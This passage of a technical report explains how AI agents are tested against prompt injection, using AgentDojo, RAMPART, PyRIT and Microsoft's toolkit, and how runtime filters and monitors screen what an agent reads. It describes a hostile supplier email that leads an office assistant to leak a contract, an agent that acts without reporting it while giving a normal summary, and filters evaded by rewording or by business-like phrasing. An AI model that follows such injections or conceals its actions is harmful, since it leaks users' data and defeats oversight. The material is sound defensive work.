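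The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT fully supports sending prompts in bulk, holding adversarial conversations, transforming prompts, and scoring and logging responses. It rated PyRIT's support for testing agents through prompts at 80% and for validating a whole agent system at 40%. The report doesn't explain how it calculated these percentages, so they are best read as the evaluators' judgement.

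The main gap is in state tracking. PyRIT evaluates an agent's text responses but doesn't natively observe its internal state or tool calls. Cloud Security Alliance's follow-up article, *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), gives the example of an agent that says it will disable a firewall. PyRIT can score the sentence but can't verify whether the agent called the firewall tool. The opposite case, in which the agent acts without reporting it, is more worrying for the office assistant. It could send out the contract and then give the employee a normal summary of the morning's mail, and a scorer that read only the summary would record a pass. The article recommends logging the agent's tool calls and comparing them with what it said.

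Testing long tasks is another weakness. PyRIT can run long conversations, but it has no built-in way to detect drift, a gradual change in an agent's behavior over many steps, so testers have to look for it themselves. The evaluators also found no support for testing how several agents coordinate.

The report's sample memory-poisoning test never writes anything to a stored memory. It consists of 20 prompts, most of which falsely claim that the model received some permission or instruction in the past, and PyRIT sends each as a single message. This tests whether a model accepts a false claim about the past, but not whether a document the assistant reads one day can corrupt what it does days later.

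The scoring in these tests is also flawed. The plan calls for separate counts of refusals, compliant answers and ambiguous ones, but the scorer only classifies each response as a refusal or not, so it can't separate compliance from ambiguity. The plan's tables with 18 and 19 refusals out of 20 illustrate the output format, and the plan lists running the tests as a next step. The evaluation is useful evidence about PyRIT's features, but it provides no measured attack success rate for GPT-4.

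The evaluators also found that PyRIT needs an expert to run it. Many models refuse to write attacks, and the quality of both attacks and scores depends on the model that produces them, so testers must spend time choosing a model for each role. The current version, 1.2.1, can connect to models from Anthropic, Google and others, and can operate a complete application through a browser, so the complaint that PyRIT had few ready-made connections beyond Azure, OpenAI and generic web endpoints is out of date. A browser connection doesn't reveal every tool call the application makes.

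### Testing a bare model or a finished application

Garak and PyRIT can both test either a bare model or a finished application, such as an office assistant. A test of the bare model measures the model's own resistance to prompt injection, while a test of the application also covers its system prompt and any runtime filters in the path of the attack.

Filters can make a model look stronger than it is. If a filter blocks a prompt and returns a standard error message, a detector looking for a trigger will probably record a pass, even though the model never received the prompt. Similarly, Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for Cohere's model because the company's service rejected the toxic prompts from their attacking model. PyRIT's scorers can help because they can check separately whether the target blocked a prompt and whether the attack achieved its objective.

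Running the same attacks with the filters off and then on shows how much the filters contribute. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed against the assistant without its filters and 20 succeed with them. The filters have stopped about 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A team that ran only the second test would know that the ASR was 2%, but not that it could rise to about 10% if an attacker got around the filters. The team could also misread garak's Z-score, which compares the application with a reference group of models, because the filters give the application an advantage.

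Even when a filter is switched on, a probe tests it only if the attack arrives through the channel the filter scans. If garak sends the full text of a hostile email through the chat box, a filter that scans incoming mail never inspects it. To test that filter, the email has to arrive in the mailbox and the assistant has to fetch it.

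## Testing the whole agent before release

After the assistant uses its own tools to fetch a hostile email from a test mailbox, the tester has to decide whether the attack worked. The assistant's reply does not reliably show this, since it may quote an instruction the assistant ignored or leave out an action it took.

When an attack aims at an action, OWASP considers looking for the effect typically more effective than scanning the model's output. The log of tool calls records what the model tried to do, while the mailbox, calendar or bank account records what changed. If the assistant tries to email the contract and an action check stops it, a test that examined only the tool calls would overstate the damage, because the company lost nothing, and checking only the outbox would miss that the attack fooled the model. The reply still matters for attacks that only change an answer.

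### AgentDojo

Researchers often test agents in a simulated workplace, where software can inspect every action and no real email goes out. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a design that later studies have reused. It has four environments, each with tools that read and change simulated data. The workspace environment, for example, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, all with invented contents.

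AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, and each pair is one security case. A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code from the mailbox to an outside address.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
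| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The cases overlap heavily, since the 240 workspace cases share only six attacker goals. The collection has grown since 2024, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

In each case, the framework puts the attack text into a placeholder in the data, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so the framework can place the attack where the agent will read it. The framework then gives the agent the user's request and lets it call tools until it finishes. Afterwards, one short program uses the agent's answer and the data before and after the run to check whether the agent completed the request. Another checks whether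 the attacker reached their goal.

Both programs are ordinary code with fixed rules, which avoids the risk that an injection manipulates a language model used as the judge. However, someone has to write the checks for every task by hand.

AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. Targeted ASR is the share of security cases in which the attacker reaches their goal.

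Usefulness needs its own scores because an agent can be safe by doing nothing. If the office assistant stops work whenever it finds a suspicious email, the attacker doesn't get the contract, but the employee doesn't get a summary either. Anyone could disable the assistant by sending it such an email. This case would leave the targeted ASR at zero but count as a failure in utility under attack. If the assistant wrote a good summary but also sent out the contract, the case would count against it in both scores.

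Debenedetti and colleagues found that the models of 2024 solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest, carried out the attacker's goal in up to 47.7% of security cases when given a generic attack message. The rate was 92% in the Slack environment, where the attacker controls much of the text that the tools return, and 0% for a travel attack that required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the check counts a half-completed attack as a failure.

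More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. To separate incompetence from resistance, AgentDojo can also run each injection task as an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes. If the agent can't do the task when its own user asks, a failed attack is little evidence of resistance.

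When a tester adds a defence, the usefulness and security scores are most informative together. One defence in the 2024 experiments, a classifier that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool's output, raised so many false alarms that the agent became significantly less useful. Another defence made the agent choose its tools before reading any untrusted data, which cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 7.5% of security cases.

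That second result partly reflects the choice of tasks. In many cases the user only wanted the agent to read something, while the attacker needed it to send or change something, so removing the tools the user's task didn't need was enough to stop the attack. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack, so the defence could not help. An office assistant that has to send replies would often have this problem.

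The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced those models several times. Researchers still use AgentDojo, though. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four environments and found that their behaviour varied substantially. AgentDojo was therefore still useful for distinguishing between models in May 2026, but the best of them may still resist nearly every attack, so the variation doesn't show how difficult the benchmark remains for the strongest current models.

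The attacks may also become outdated sooner than the tasks. A new model may have learned to resist a well-known message from 2024 but still follow a new one. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and built AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks. They also proposed counting a case as a success for the attacker if any attack in a collection works. Choosing the most effective of four messages for each task raised the attacker's success rate by another 10%. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore means much more if the tester has also used new attacks designed for the agent and its defences.

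### RAMPART

AgentDojo uses an invented workplace, but a company about to release an office assistant needs to test its own agent with its own tools. Microsoft released RAMPART for this purpose in May 2026. It runs inside pytest, a widely used Python testing tool, so engineers can keep agent tests alongside their other tests.

The team first writes an adapter, which is code that opens a session with the agent, sends it requests and returns its responses. OWASP advises testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, because a simplified copy would be a different agent.

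The team then describes a scenario, such as the sample test in Microsoft's *RAMPART Documentation*, which combines planted content, a request to summarise quarterly reports and a check on whether the agent called its email tool. For the office assistant, the team would plant the supplier's email and use the employee's usual request.

During a run, RAMPART plants the content, sends the request through the adapter and passes each response to an evaluator. According to Microsoft's *Overview*, the built-in evaluators can check for a tool call, text in the response or a side effect. Teams can combine them, for example to require that the agent called the email tool and that a message reached a dummy outside mailbox. A test can last several turns, using messages that are either fixed or written by a language model, and it stops early if the evaluator finds a match.

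The condition for counting an attack as successful has to suit the agent's task. An agent doesn't need email to summarise quarterly reports, so any use of the email tool in the sample test is suspicious. But if an employee has asked the office assistant to reply to a customer, the same condition would flag a legitimate reply as a successful attack. The team would need to check the recipient or the attachment instead.

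An evaluator reports only whether something happened. In an attack test, a match means the agent behaved unsafely. RAMPART also has tests for good behaviour, in which a match means the agent did what it should. Microsoft calls these tests "probes", but unlike garak's probes, they send no attacks. A team needs them because an assistant that never sends mail would pass every test for leaks. AgentDojo scores usefulness for the same reason.

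Evaluators also depend on what the adapter returns. In Microsoft's *pytest Integration*, each result has a label showing whether it is based on the response alone, tool calls, or tool calls and side effects. A pass based only on the response is weak evidence.

Each test ends in a pass or a fail, so a team can add the tests to its build pipeline (the automated system that builds and tests each software change) and block any change that fails. An engineer who connects the assistant to a new calendar can add a test for hostile calendar entries at the same time. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* describes RAMPART as primarily a test harness, so a pass shows only that the agent handled the scenarios the team has written.

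### Safe in eight runs out of ten

Like garak, RAMPART can repeat a test to allow for the randomness in a model's output. It starts a new session each time and passes the agent if enough of the runs are safe. Microsoft's example policy requires an action to be safe "in at least 80 percent of runs".

Suppose a team repeats a test ten times under this rule, so the agent passes if at least eight runs are safe. If each run is independently safe with probability p, then:

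P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten safe runs. For an agent that is safe in only 70% of runs, they are 23.3%, 12.1% and 2.8%. Together they give it about a 38% chance of passing, even though it falls well short of the standard.

| True share of safe runs | Passes with at least 8 of 10 safe | Passes with at least 40 of 50 safe | Passes with all 10 safe |
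|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 8% | 3% |
| 80% | 68% | 58% | 11% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | 35% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The rule can also fail an agent that meets the standard. An agent that is safe exactly 80% of the time fails about a third of its ten-run tests. Engineers who see such failures may simply run the test again, which makes an agent below the standard more likely to pass. With up to three attempts, an agent that is safe 70% of the time has about a 76% chance of passing at least once. Using 50 runs per test cuts that agent's chance of passing a single test to 8%, but each test costs five times as much.

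The last column matters because Microsoft's instructions for repeated tests contain two conflicting rules. Under the first, any unsafe run makes the whole group fail. Under the second, a threshold of 0.8 requires at least 80% of runs to be safe. At that threshold, an agent with nine safe runs and one unsafe run would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. The published example policy is consistent with the second. A team can find out which rule its version applies by running a test that is deliberately unsafe once in ten runs. At the default threshold of 100%, both rules give the same result.

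Even ten safe runs out of ten are limited evidence. An agent that failed 25% of the time would still pass all ten runs in about one of every 18 such tests. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 runs without a failure.

An 80% standard is also lenient for an agent that handles confidential files. If the assistant resists the supplier's email in 80% of runs, an attacker who sends it three times has about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. Microsoft makes a more modest claim for the threshold, that if an agent that used to pass drops below it, something has changed. The threshold is better suited to detecting such changes than to certifying that an agent is secure.

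Running the same attack email ten times measures how consistently the agent handles that email, but the result could be very different for another wording. A team with time for 100 runs may learn more from testing ten different emails ten times each than from testing one email 100 times.

Technical errors also affect the count. If the mail server is down for three of the ten runs and the other seven are safe, the agent fails the 80% rule, but RAMPART's summary would show an ASR of 0% because it excludes errors from that calculation. The summary also combines results from different tests. In Microsoft's sample report, one test leaked data in one of its two runs, but the overall ASR was 20% because the total included three safe runs of other tests.

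### The Agent Governance Toolkit's red-team command

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, presented in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), also has a red-team testing command that, like RAMPART, can block a change in the build pipeline. Microsoft's *Red-Team Testing Your AI Agents* describes two parts, a scan of system prompts and a set of scripted attacks called playbooks. Neither appears to test a working agent, so the command's grade out of 100 probably does not measure how well an agent resists attacks, though a reader could easily take it that way.

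The scan reads a folder of system prompts and grades each one on 12 categories of defence, including indirect injection, data leakage and social engineering. A prompt needs at least a C to pass, unless the team sets a higher minimum. In Microsoft's example, the prompt for a payment assistant scores 100 out of 100. It contains an instruction for each category, including instructions to treat user-supplied data as untrusted and to ignore emotional pressure.

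The scan examines only the prompt's wording and does not run the prompt on a model. Microsoft's remedy for any gap it finds is to add a sentence on the missing subject, so a team could score 100 before building the agent.

The example prompt also tells the assistant to limit excessive requests and require proper authentication for payments, but a language model can't enforce either without other software to count the requests and verify the user. OWASP warns that controls that exist only in a system prompt are not enforced against injection.

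Microsoft doesn't explain how the scan recognises a defence, but a separate scanner with very similar categories uses simple pattern matching. Chen's *78% of Production AI Systems Score F on Prompt Defense* reports that scanner's results for 1,646 leaked system prompts from products including ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor. The average score was 36 out of 100, and 78.3% of the prompts received the lowest grade. Chen argues that pattern matching is suitable because a prompt either contains a given instruction or doesn't. This is a reasonable way to measure what prompts contain, but Chen didn't test the products with attacks, so the result doesn't show that 78% of them would fail. A product with a short prompt may still have a resistant model and strong action checks.

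The second part of the command runs five playbooks with 13 steps in total. They cover prompt injection, privilege escalation (gaining permissions that the agent shouldn't have), data theft, abuse of tool combinations and collusion between agents. The documentation suggests that the playbooks test only the policy layer, the rules that the toolkit applies to an agent's actions, so they may be less like RAMPART than they sound.

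Microsoft's playbooks don't appear to run the agent, though Microsoft doesn't say so outright. After a failure, it advises strengthening the policies, for example by restricting dangerous combinations of tools. In the examples, the user identifies the target only by a name such as "payment-agent", without an address, an adapter or a model. The sample job for the build pipeline installs the toolkit, runs the tests and saves a report, but never starts an agent.

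Another tester in the toolkit, described in Microsoft's *Prompt Injection Detection & Input Security*, sends eight fixed attacks directly to the component that applies the policies, without involving a model. The sample policy blocks phrases that appear in some of those attacks, so it would stop those attacks but might miss the same requests in different words.

### What 100 out of 100 shows

A score of 100 on the prompt scan means that the prompt contains recognised wording for all 12 categories. The same score on the playbooks probably means that the policy layer stopped all 13 scripted steps. An assistant could get both scores and still send out the contract after reading the supplier's email, if its model followed the injection and its policies allowed the message.

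The default pass mark for playbooks, 70% "resilience", is harder to interpret. If each step counts equally, a three-step playbook can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and a two-step playbook only 0%, 50% or 100%. A 70% mark then already requires every step to hold, so raising it to 90%, as Microsoft suggests for critical agents, would make no difference to any single playbook. If the mark instead applies to all 13 steps together, a target could fail all three steps of the prompt-injection playbook and still pass with 77%.

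Resilience has a different meaning elsewhere in the toolkit. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification for tests that deliberately introduce faults, defines it as the success rate during the test as a percentage of the normal success rate. An agent that normally completes 60% of its tasks and completes 57% during a simulated attack would score 95. A score of 100 would mean only that the attack had not reduced the agent's success rate. The draft doesn't connect this formula to the playbooks.

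In the tutorial's sample report, the overall score is 92 even though the prompt and all five playbooks score 100. No weighted average of the displayed scores can produce 92, so a team would do better to read the individual results.

A control that passes its tests may also be inactive in the finished agent. Microsoft's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Mapping* rates the toolkit's coverage of prompt injection as partial. For six of the ten risks on the OWASP list, it describes detection modules that are not connected to the toolkit's normal enforcement process. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that if a developer forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action, even though a dashboard may show the agent as "governed".

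Testing the policy layer separately can still find faults that a test of the whole agent would miss. If the model resists 99 of 100 hostile emails, its action checks face at most one attack, so a broken check could easily go unnoticed. OWASP therefore recommends sending crafted tool calls directly to the access controls, without the model. For the office assistant, a team could submit 100 requests to email confidential files to outside addresses and confirm that the checks block them all. The team would then need a test such as RAMPART's, with the supplier's email in the mailbox, to find out how often the agent makes such a request and whether the same checks are active when it does.

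## How runtime filters screen what an agent reads

A runtime filter inspects text on its way to the model and tries to keep attacks like the supplier's email from influencing the assistant. If it succeeds, action checks have less to stop. Filters range from short lists of suspicious phrases to large language models, but they all have to pick out rare attacks from harmless mail that is also full of instructions.

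### From the mailbox to the model

The filter has to work between the mail server and the model to screen the supplier's email. For example, *Model Armor*, a guide to a command-line tool for Google Workspace, describes an option that sends a fetched Gmail message to Google's filtering service, also called Model Armor, before the agent receives it.

A filter on the chat box alone would inspect only the employee's request, which is harmless. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) describe a defence whose first layer scans only the user's input. They acknowledge that this layer gives no protection against indirect injection, so they added a second scanner for every passage the chatbot retrieves from its document store. Microsoft lets developers apply its Prompt Shields filter to user input, tool responses or both.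 The office assistant's filter has to cover the results of every tool, including file searches and calendar look-ups.

The software may clean up a message before scoring it. Ahmed and colleagues convert unusual characters to standard ones, collapse extra spaces and decode Base64 passages, so that a rule written for plain text can match a disguised instruction.

The software also has to split long messages, because many filters can process only a short passage at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, which documents a free classifier, gives a limit of 512 tokens, less than a page of English, and recommends scanning the parts of a longer text in parallel. Among hosted services, Prompt Shields accepts 10,000 characters per request, according to TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*, and longer requests fail unless the developer splits them. In June 2025 Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*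 gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for injection detection, beyond which the service became less accurate but returned no error. This is more dangerous than a failed request, because a developer who submitted a 30-page contract would get a normal-looking verdict.

Splitting also increases false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, a harmless ten-segment contract has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of triggering at least one alarm. Errors within one document are probably related, which would lower the figure, but long documents will still trigger more false alarms than short ones.

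The filter then gives each segment a score, often between 0 and 1. In Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000. Most real messages are less clear-cut, so the developer must choose a threshold for flagging them. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. Google Cloud's Model Armor offers this choice as confidence levels. At "HIGH", it reports only text that it rates as very likely to be an attack, while at "LOW_AND_ABOVE" it also reports text with only weak signs of one.

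A message below the threshold passes. Above it, the developer can choose among several responses:

- Flagging lets the message through with a warning or a log entry. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter for the company's coding agent that adds a warning to the model's context, telling it to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. For agents that operate a computer through screenshots, Anthropic has classifiers that steer the model to ask the user for confirmation before it acts.
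- Stripping removes the suspicious passage and passes the rest.
- Blocking withholds the whole message.

Ahmed and colleagues use two thresholds for user messages, a lower one for flagging and a higher one for blocking. They chose the blocking threshold to maximise precision, because a mistaken block does more harm than a mistaken flag.

Stripping would suit the supplier's email best, since the employee would still get a summary of the invoice. But the filter has to locate the injected passage, and few filters can. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 defence papers, and only six of the defences work at the level of a segment or a single token. Eight reject the entire context when they find an attack, so the assistant could lose the whole morning's mail.

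### Pattern rules

The simplest filters compare text with a list of known attack phrases. Ahmed and colleagues group theirs into commands to ignore earlier instructions, attempts to give the model a new role, and requests for the system prompt. These filters return a match or no match with almost no delay. Their rules are also quick to change, so a team could block a new attack phrase the day it discovers it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), Meta's open-source collection of filters for agents, includes a scanner for custom rules, intended for any developer who can write a search pattern.

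An attacker can avoid a rule by rewording the instruction. A broad rule catches more wordings but also more harmless mail, such as a supplier's request to disregard the previous invoice. Ahmed and colleagues therefore run a small classifier after their rules. Their complete system, which also checks the chatbot's answers, wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless customer-support questions from a public collection and added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds. Business email contains far more instructions, so it would probably be a harder test.

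### Small trained classifiers

A small classifier is a language model that outputs a label instead of text. Its developer trains it on thousands of messages labelled as attacks or harmless, so it can recognise attacks whose wording doesn't appear in any rule. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, small enough to run on every message.

On a private set of English jailbreak attempts, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. The first Prompt Guard caught only 21.2% at the same false positive rate. Meta attributes the improvement to a training method that penalises the model for being overconfident about harmless text. However, the test used direct jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence of how well the model detects instructions hidden in content such as an invoice.

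Meta also compared classifiers on AgentDojo, where the attacks do arrive through tools. With each filter set to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%, Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks and Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2%. Prompt Guard 2 is Meta's own product, and AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed templates of the kind it is designed to recognise.

Screening adds little delay and costs little. The larger version takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre chip. The smaller one takes 19.3 milliseconds but catches fewer attacks (88.7% on the jailbreak set). Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens for the hosted version, so screening 10,000 emails of 500 tokens each would cost about 20 cents.

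Protect AI's detector was the leading open-source classifier in 2024, but Cankurt reports in *LLM Guard* that the company's filtering toolkit and its models are now archived and that the last release was in May 2025. A classifier still works after its developer abandons it, but it is no longer trained on newer attacks.

### Trigger words and PIGuard

Small classifiers often learn to react to individual words such as "ignore", because these words are more common in attacks than elsewhere and reacting to them alone can be enough to do well in training. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that Protect AI's detector flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code. They call this kind of false positive over-defence, also known as over-blocking.

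The NotInject test set measures how often filters flag harmless text that contains words common in attacks. Its 113 trigger words were chosen by comparing word frequencies in attacks and harmless text, then narrowing the results with the help of a language model and three human reviewers. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked them. Any sentence that a filter flags is a false positive.

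Li and Liu also built a classifier, first called InjecGuard and later renamed PIGuard, designed to avoid the shortcut. After initial training, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the classifier flagged had to be a trigger. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using combinations of these words, added the texts to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch.

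The extra texts cut the share of NotInject sentences that the classifier wrongly flagged from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the classifier caught slightly more attacks than before. A standard method for removing shortcuts reduced false positives almost as much, but the classifier missed many more attacks.

The table gives the results for several filters. Attacks and ordinary harmless texts came from existing public benchmarks, and the times are per text.

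| Filter | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | NotInject sentences flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI's detector | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% | 16 ms |
| PIGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% | 15 ms |
| Lakera Guard (hosted) | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% | 710 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 787 ms |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 7,907 ms |

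PIGuard performed nearly as well as GPT-4o in a small fraction of the time. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training texts and the NotInject sentences, using much the same method, so PIGuard's advantage may be smaller on text written by people. PIGuard still flagged about one in seven ordinary harmless texts, so it would be unusable for automatically blocking mail in a busy mailbox unless real mail proved much easier to classify.

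In one evaluation, the first Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. But *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model, at a threshold of 0.5, caught only 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. The test data differed, and the two teams may also have treated the model's separate "injection" label differently. Meta dropped that label from the second version after finding it "too broad to be useful". A filter's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test set and threshold.

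Newer classifiers handle trigger words better, though not perfectly. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general safety classifiers on NotInject. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. For Qwen3Guard the rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and for WildGuard from 0.9% to 2.7%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. But a classifier can score well on NotInject by flagging very little. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of the 339 sentences in Li and Liu's test, but it missed more than 70% of the attacks.

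### Hosted services

With a hosted service, the developer sends text to a provider and gets back a verdict. Model Armor and Prompt Shields both work this way. The provider runs and updates the filter, so the developer doesn't have to maintain a model that may soon be out of date. However, the service adds a network delay, and the developer has to send the company's mail to the provider.

Both services can report an attack without stopping it. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* lists two modes, "inspect only" and "inspect and block". Prompt Shields returns one value for whether it detected an attack and another for whether it filtered the text. In Microsoft's sample response, the attack was detected but not filtered. Reporting without blocking lets a team count false alarms during a trial period before it starts to block mail, but attacks can still get through if the team forgets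 to change the setting afterward.

Microsoft recommends switching from blocking to annotation when false positives are a problem, and suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning. Exempting sources needs care, because a colleague's shared folder may seem trustworthy but can contain a contract that an outsider drafted.

Prompt Shields also has an option called Spotlighting, which converts documents to Base64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's request. Spotlighting does not itself flag attacks. The converted text uses more tokens, and the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its answer. Microsoft leaves the option off by default.

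Microsoft's guide to Prompt Shields describes the attacks the service looks for but gives no detection or false positive rates. A company would have to estimate both on its own mail, using planted attacks for the detection rate and a sample of ordinary messages for the false positive rate.

### Larger models as judges

A developer can also use a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text contains an injection. This judge can consider meaning, follow a written policy and explain its verdict. In Li and Liu's test, GPT-4o caught the most attacks, excluding filters that flagged most harmless text, but it took almost eight seconds per text, about 500 times as long as PIGuard. Current models may be faster or more accurate, but a judge still adds a full model call for each text. Injected text can also manipulate the judge, as it can when a judge is used in testing.

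AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, uses a model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated goal. The model checks whether the agent has departed from its task, so it doesn't have to recognise the injection itself.

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel agent that reads a review page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside site. Prompt Guard scans the page first and drops it if it detects an attack. If Prompt Guard misses the attack, the agent may start to summarise the chat history. AlignmentCheck should then detect that this is unrelated to planning a trip and halt the agent before the data leaves. For the office assistant, the equivalent sign would be a search for a confidential contract when the user had asked for a summary of the mail.

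According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of the attacks in one of Meta's private test sets, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Chennabasappa and colleagues described it as "still experimental" in April 2025, although Meta already used LlamaFirewall in production. AlignmentCheck needs a capable model to follow the agent's work throughout, which makes it far more expensive than scanning each email once. It may also miss attacks that stay within the task, such as a false account number on an invoice that the employee asked the assistant to pay.

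### Activation probes

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. An activation probe is a small classifier that checks these numbers for signs of an injection. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe can add very little computation. However, building a probe requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet depends on the provider to build one.

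*PIShield* (2025) describes a detector of this kind that needs only one pass through the text, without generating a response or retraining the model. It had the lowest average false positive rate of the methods compared on the harmless test sets. The difference was clearest on long texts, where several other methods raised false alarms extremely often. Two of those, AttentionTracker and TaskTracker, also read a model's internal signals, so access to the internals doesn't guarantee a good detector. The choice of signals and training text also matters.

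Wang and colleagues found only three defences of this type among the 41 papers they surveyed. These mostly refuse the whole request when they detect something unusual, even though internal signals could in principle help locate the injected passage.

Anthropic's listed defences for Claude include both classifiers and probes. Claude Code's auto mode has a filter called a "prompt-injection probe", which scans files, web pages and command output before they enter the agent's context. Anthropic doesn't explain how it works internally, so it may be an activation probe or a classifier that reads only the text. Anthropic publishes a detection rate for the component that judges the agent's actions, but no separate rate for this filter. The company describes in more detail what its browser filters look for, including hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons or menus.

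### One hostile email in 10,000

When attacks are rare, a filter can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day, one of them hostile, and its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail. On an average day the filter raises 0.9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

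In general, if p is the share of items that are hostile, r is the share of attacks the filter catches and f is its false positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Security engineers call this the base-rate problem, and Jacob and colleagues designed their benchmark around it. They trained their own detector, PromptShield (unrelated to Microsoft's Prompt Shields), and compared it with other filters at a false positive rate of 0.1%. PromptShield caught 65.3% of attacks, while the best earlier filter, the first Prompt Guard, caught 9.4%. The table applies several published and hypothetical rates to the company's 10,000 emails.

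| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless mail flagged | Alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 101 | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, at Meta's jailbreak rates | 97.5% | 1% | 101 | 1.0% |
| PromptShield detector | 65.3% | 0.1% | 11 | 6% |
| Filter needed for half of alarms to be real | 90% | 0.009% | 2 | 50% |

Cutting false positives tenfold greatly increases the share of alarms that are real attacks, while catching more attacks barely changes it. In exchange for fewer false positives, the PromptShield detector misses about a third of attacks. Its test left out tool calls, multi-turn conversations and attacks tuned by an algorithm, so the detector could miss more in a real agent.

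The results depend heavily on how common attacks are. If one email in 100 were hostile, as might happen at a public support address during an attack, nearly half of the first filter's alarms would be real. If the filter screened an ordinary user's own chat messages, almost all of its alarms would be false because, as Jacob and colleagues point out, users rarely attack themselves. Model providers therefore have reason to be cautious about applying one filter to all their traffic.

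The company's response to an alarm matters as much as the false-alarm rate. If the filter blocks every flagged email, about 100 legitimate messages a day never reach the assistant. If people review the alarms, they'll see about 100 harmless emails for each attack and may stop looking carefully. Adding a warning to the model's context, as in Claude Code, does much less harm when the alarm is false, but the model still has to resist the attack.

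A second, slower filter can then check just the messages that the first one flags. At GPT-4o's speed in Li and Liu's test, checking all 10,000 emails one after another would take about 22 hours, while checking 101 would take 13 minutes. The second filter can't catch an attack that the first one missed, so the first needs a low threshold for flagging messages. The second filter will also remove fewer false alarms if both react to the same trigger words.

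### Attacks written as ordinary business

Suppose the supplier's email asks for a copy of the signed contract to be sent to the supplier's new lawyers, at an address it provides. It contains no hidden text and no command to ignore anything. An attacker could send this email, but so could an honest supplier. A filter that reads only the message has to give both the same score, so it will either let the attack through or stop the honest request. More training can't solve this, because the two emails have the same text.

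Information about where a text came from can help filters detect attacks. Microsoft's example of a document attack is an instruction to post a notice about a security breach on the company blog. That could be a normal request from an employee, but there is no reason for a reference document to contain such an order to the assistant. Knowing the source helps less with email, because most business emails contain a request to the recipient. A filter that treated every outside request as an attack would flag much of the mailbox.

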